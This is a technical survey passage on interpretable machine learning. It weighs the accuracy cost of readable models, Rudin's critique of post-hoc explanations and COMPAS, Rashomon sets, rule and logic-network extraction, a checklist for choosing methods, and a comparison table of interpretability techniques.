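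This formula can't usefully predict a neural network's accuracy. A network with a million 32-bit weights belongs to a class of 2^32,000,000 models. Even with 1.2 million training images, the formula gives a gap of about 3, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Dziugaite and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more general measure of a model class's capacity. They split test error into the lowest error the class could achieve and the extra error from limited data. A constraint can only raise the first part or leave it unchanged, but it may reduce the second, so test error can rise or fall overall. This is consistent with the interpretable CNN doing worse on one task and better on another.

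Requiring a readable model can reduce accuracy in two ways: the best readable model may be less accurate than the best model in a larger class, and the extra error from learning on limited data may also be larger. This extra error usually shrinks like √(C/n), where C is the capacity of the class and n is the number of training examples, but it can shrink like C/n if the class contains a nearly perfect model. Suppose n is 1,000. Ignoring constants, a readable class with a capacity of 10 and no nearly perfect model has an extra error of about 0.1, while a larger class with a capacity of 40 that does contain one has an extra error of about 0.04.

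Requiring a readable model may also increase the computation needed for training. A rule such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)" is easy to read, but finding a good rule with three such clauses is intractable in general, under a standard assumption in computer science. The same rule can be written as a list of "or" statements that must all hold, each taking one item from every clause. This example becomes eight statements, starting with "A or C or E". Learning a rule in this longer form is tractable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those that explicitly optimise for sparse models took significantly longer to train.

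### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for starting with a readable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) treats an explanation as a second model that copies the first. A perfect copy would make the original unnecessary, but a copy that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which ones.

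A simple model fitted to copy another model's outputs may rely on different factors, even if the outputs always match. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race affected the linear model's output, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS could produce similar scores without using race.

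Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar rates of correct and false alarms to COMPAS, which predicts reoffending using more than 130 inputs. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Typing errors are also more likely on long questionnaires. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

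The COMPAS comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because it only shows that three rules perform as well as a secret questionnaire. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would be readable if it were not a trade secret. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is better evidence. Its organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached, but readable models performed just as well on the data.

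In Rudin's work on New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and built better features, which improved the predictions significantly. A comparison on a fixed dataset would not show that gain.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This would be easier to enforce, since a regulator would not have to prove that such a model exists, and it would produce the comparisons that are missing for many of these methods.

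### The argument from many good models

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) explain why an accurate, readable model might exist. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and they call these models the Rashomon set. The larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

Suppose a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are nearly optimal. If the simple models were a random sample of the class, 526 of them would have a more than 99% chance of including a nearly optimal one. If only 0.1% of the class were nearly optimal, it would take 5,156 simple models to exceed a 99% chance.

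In practice, simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues say that this example is artificial. Their guarantee also depends on the models' true error rates, so nobody can check whether it applies. But they suggest that if very different algorithms score about the same on a dataset, the set of good models is probably large and a readable one is worth searching for.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why this happens so often with data about people. Whether someone is arrested within two years depends partly on chance events that no dataset records. If a model is wrong on 5% of clean labels and chance flips 20% of the labels, its error rises to 23%, and its measured error varies almost twice as much from one sample to the next. Complex models then do worse on new data than in training, analysts switch to simpler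 ones, and a larger share of those simpler models is nearly optimal. The researchers found this increase in the share of nearly optimal models in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

The argument is much weaker for photographs. Chance has little to do with whether a picture shows a cat, so a complex model can do better by using fine detail that a simple one can't.

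### Replies to Rudin

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), there is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy only if none of the accurate models is interpretable. That depends on the dataset, so it isn't sensible to claim that the trade-off always exists or that it never does.

The argument about imperfect copies applies to explanations that approximate a whole model. An occlusion experiment measures only the effect of covering one patch, and it can do so exactly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations of single predictions can reveal details that an overall account misses, as long as researchers validate the explanations and state their limits.

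Without that validation, Rudin's worry still applies. In *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) cite studies in which different explainers give systematically different explanations of the same predictions. They call for neural networks that are interpretable by design, rather than a return to traditional readable models.

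Rudin's alternative for images is the prototype network, which she helped invent. The matches it finds between an image and its prototypes can depend on image compression, so a model designed to be interpretable still needs testing.

### Tables, images and text

Tabular data are arranged like a spreadsheet, with one case per row and one measured quantity per column. The columns are often meaningful on their own, whereas a single pixel means nothing until a network combines it with others. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) therefore limits to tabular data the claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate, and contrasts such data with images and language.

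According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, generally outperform neural networks on tabular data. Additive models, which add up a separate curve for each column, remain competitive with neural networks, particularly on small datasets.

Readable models still lose some accuracy in some cases. *XNNTab* (2025) combines a neural network for tabular data with a sparse autoencoder. It beat the readable baselines on nearly all of its datasets, so the baselines had missed some useful information in those datasets.

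A short formula also doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the columns it uses. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each column of two datasets. The researchers then took the ten most predictive columns and kept the five that people understood best. Accuracy stayed high, but they haven't yet tested the resulting explanations on users.

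For images and text, the paired results are the best guide to cost, and they vary too much for one general figure.

### Extracting rules or logic from a trained network

Two studies from late 2026 turn networks trained on tabular data into a more readable form. One of them, *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), evolves lists of if-then rules. Its algorithm combines and alters a population of 100 rule lists over 200 generations. It favours lists that agree with the network's answers and, in one version, lists with fewer conditions.

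On a breast cancer dataset, asking for short lists cut their average length from 38.6 conditions to 1.5. The network, trained on the 80% of cases without extreme values, got every ordinary test case right, while the short lists got 94.7% right. On cases with extreme values, the lists scored 92.5% and the network 75.9%. The lists lost this advantage when the network's training range covered 95% of the data, where the network scored 98.7% on the extreme cases and the lists 93.0%.

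These figures measure accuracy against the true diagnosis, not agreement with the network, but we can infer some of the disagreement from them. The network made no mistakes on the ordinary cases, so the short lists contradicted it on 5.3% of them. On the extreme cases the accuracies differ by 16.6 points, so the lists contradicted the network on at least 16.6% of them. The lists may classify the extreme cases more accurately than the network does, but disagreeing with it makes them worse explanations of it.

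The network may not have been needed to produce the rules either. Short rule lists evolved directly from the true labels scored 95.3% and 92.2% on the same two tests. Kodavanti and colleagues' method is more useful when the original data are gone. In that case, they feed the network random inputs and learn rules from its outputs. On a heart disease dataset, this lowered the rules' accuracy from 90.0% to 83.5%, probably because some random combinations of measurements could not occur in a real patient.

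In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) train a network of logic gates. Its first layer turns measurements into yes-or-no conditions, later units combine pairs of inputs with operations such as "and" and "or", and the last layer counts votes for each class. In one example, a patient gets eight votes for hepatitis C and seven for healthy, and a reader can trace those votes back to thresholds on three blood tests.

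An ordinary network acts as the teacher during training:

loss = α × T² × (difference from the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − α) × ordinary loss.

The temperature T softens the teacher's probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong answers were nearly right. The parameter α sets how much weight the training loss gives to matching the teacher.

Suh and Jha tested this on 20 datasets, using accuracy averaged over classes. The best logic network for each dataset came within a point of the teacher or beat it on eight, and fell more than 10 points short on four. On a COMPAS dataset, the logic network scored 68.4% and the teacher 68.9%, in line with Rudin's claim. On a letter-recognition dataset, they scored 75.5% and 97.0%. Picking the best of several versions by test score overstates the logic networks' accuracy, so the true gaps are probably somewhat wider.

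Suh and Jha discard the teacher after training and use the logic network in its place, rather than to explain it. Replacing the original network is also the safer way to use extracted rules, provided they are accurate enough to make the decisions themselves. Less accurate rules can't explain the network's decisions where the two disagree, and those are the cases that most need explaining.

### Five questions in order

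A person choosing a method can rule out most of them by asking:

1. May the model be retrained?
2. What is the explanation for?
3. Are concept labels available?
4. How much accuracy can be lost?
5. Which test would show the explanation to be wrong?

The first question is whether the network can be retrained, because the answer rules out the most methods. If it can't, the remaining options are heat maps, experiments on inputs or neurons, and a second network. Someone who sees only the model's outputs has fewer options still, because they can't compute gradients or read neurons. For language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of interpretable training, including sparse features, weights and attention, but only a developer can use them.

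The purpose decides what counts as success. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, complain that most methods have generic goals and no intended user. These are some common purposes and a reasonable starting point for each:

| Purpose | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a model relies on the wrong cue | A heat map, then changes to the input |
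| Let an expert correct predictions | A concept bottleneck without a residual path |
| Give someone grounds to challenge a decision | A readable model that makes the decision itself |
| Find unexpected behaviour in a language model | Neurons, then a sparse autoencoder |
| Certify that a model has no harmful feature | No method is reliable enough yet |

If people can challenge a model's decisions, the model needs to be readable, because the person challenging a decision and the organization defending it want different things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) shows that post-hoc explanations are ambiguous even for standard algorithms on simple datasets. A lender could choose whichever explanation suited it, and a rejected applicant would have no way to prove that explanation wrong. The paper also suggests letting outsiders examine the model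 directly.

Concept labels matter if people will read or correct named concepts. A few hundred reliable labels are enough to test a method, but training a concept bottleneck may take hundreds of thousands. Labels from a language model or CLIP are cheaper, but correcting the concepts of a model trained on them tends to make its predictions worse. Prototype and B-cos networks can be trained without concept labels.

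The acceptable loss of accuracy depends on how many mistakes people catch. Suppose an ordinary network is wrong in 5% of cases and staff catch a tenth of its mistakes, leaving uncaught mistakes in 4.5% of cases. An interpretable network that is wrong in 7% of cases leaves fewer uncaught mistakes only if staff catch more than about 36% of them. This assumes staff don't overrule correct answers, but people using ProtoPNet often did in Kim and colleagues' bird study.

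A small test set can't reliably show which model is more accurate when they differ by only a percentage point or two. For a model that is 95% accurate, 1,000 test cases give a margin of about 1.4 points either way. Testing both models on the same cases helps, because only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison.

Before anyone looks at an explanation, it is worth writing down a test that could show it is wrong. For example, "replacing this corner of the image will change at least 5% of the diagnoses" can be tested, but "the network looks at the lungs" is too vague to be proved wrong. Anyone who can't think of such a test should not use the explanation to justify a decision.

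### A classifier already in service

A hospital might buy a classifier for chest X-rays, see only its outputs, and suspect that it uses something other than the lungs. Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some X-rays, which indicates the type of machine rather than the patient's condition.

The hospital can't retrain the classifier and wants to find a wrong cue, so it should begin with occlusion. If covering the corner with the printed word lowers the score, the classifier may be relying on that word. Staff need the position of the word in a few hundred images, but no medical concept labels.

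To test this, staff erase the word from 400 X-rays and fill the space with matching background. As a control, they erase a patch of the same size elsewhere in each image. If erasing the word changes the diagnosis in 48 images and erasing the control patch changes it in 3, the classifier is relying on the word. If the numbers were 5 and 3, the word highlighted in the heat map would have little effect on the diagnosis. Staff could also paste the word into X-rays from fixed machines to test whether adding it changes the diagnosis.

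None of this affects the classifier's accuracy. Blanking out the corner of every future X-ray might change it, so the hospital would have to measure accuracy again before doing that. The experiment also doesn't fully explain any patient's diagnosis. If the hospital needed full explanations, it would have to ask for a different model.

### A classifier not yet trained

Now suppose the hospital is building its own classifier for arthritis in knee X-rays, so it is free to choose the design. It wants radiologists to check the classifier's answers and correct mistakes. Radiologists already grade the relevant features, so the concepts have agreed meanings. All of this favours a plain concept bottleneck.

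The hospital could start by labelling about 9,000 X-rays, which would take about 91,000 labels for ten concepts, since a quarter of Koh and colleagues' data was enough for their model. It can then train the bottleneck and an ordinary network on that sample, using several seeds for each, and see whether the gap between them justifies more labelling.

If the bottleneck does worse, the hospital should first look for a missing concept and add a residual path only as a last resort. Before the classifier goes into use, the radiologists should correct its concepts on a separate set of X-rays, in the order they would normally work. If the average error rises after the first few corrections, the design has failed at its main purpose, even if it is accurate without corrections.

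For a prediction from patient records, the hospital should start by training boosted trees, an additive model and a short rule list side by side, since all three take little compute. If a readable model comes within the acceptable loss, the hospital has no reason to build a neural network and then explain it.

### All the methods compared

In this table, "good" means that the evidence supports the method with few exceptions, "fair" means that it works but has known failures, and "poor" means that it does little or that tests contradict it. For restrictions, "good" means that the method works on most trained networks as they are, and "poor" means that it needs special training, scarce labels or one kind of data. Error ratios compare a method's error with that of an ordinary network.

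Only readable models that make the decisions themselves are rated "good" for faithfulness, because there is no separate network that they could describe incorrectly. The table has no row for the penalty on irrelevant inputs, because the penalty changes what a network relies on but doesn't explain the network.

| Method | Disentangling | Semantic explanation | Few restrictions | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
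|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Poor | Poor | Good | Good: network unchanged | Fair, for the change each map describes |
| Feature visualisation | Poor | Poor | Good | Good: network unchanged | Poor |
| Descriptions of single neurons | Fair | Fair | Good | Good: network unchanged | Fair |
| Explainer network | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good: network unchanged, but the copy's error ratio is 1.1 to 5.5 | Poor |
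| Sparse autoencoder | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good: network unchanged | Poor overall, fair for entries tested one by one |
| Rules extracted to explain a network | Good | Good | Poor: tables only | Good: network unchanged | Poor unless agreement is high |
| Filter loss and mask | Fair | Fair | Poor | Mixed: error ratio 0.63 to 3.4 | Fair |
| Prototype network | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair: error ratio 0.88 to 1.19 on birds | Fair: exact sum, doubtful matches |
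| B-cos network, converted | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair: error ratio 0.93 to 1.19 | Fair: exact division, weak forecasts |
| Plain concept bottleneck | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair: error ratio 1.14 to 1.39 on birds, no loss on knees | Fair |
| Bottleneck with a residual path or embeddings | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair: usually better than a plain bottleneck | Poor |
| Post-hoc or label-free bottleneck | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
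| SoLU | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good: equal text prediction | Fair: may hide weak features |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor: 100 to 1,000 times the computation for equal ability | Fair |
| Concept layer in a language model | Fair | Fair | Poor | Unknown at full size | Fair: exact for the last step only |
| Rules or logic network making the decisions | Good | Good | Poor: tables only | Mixed: logic networks within 1 point on 8 of 20 datasets, over 10 behind on 4 | Good |
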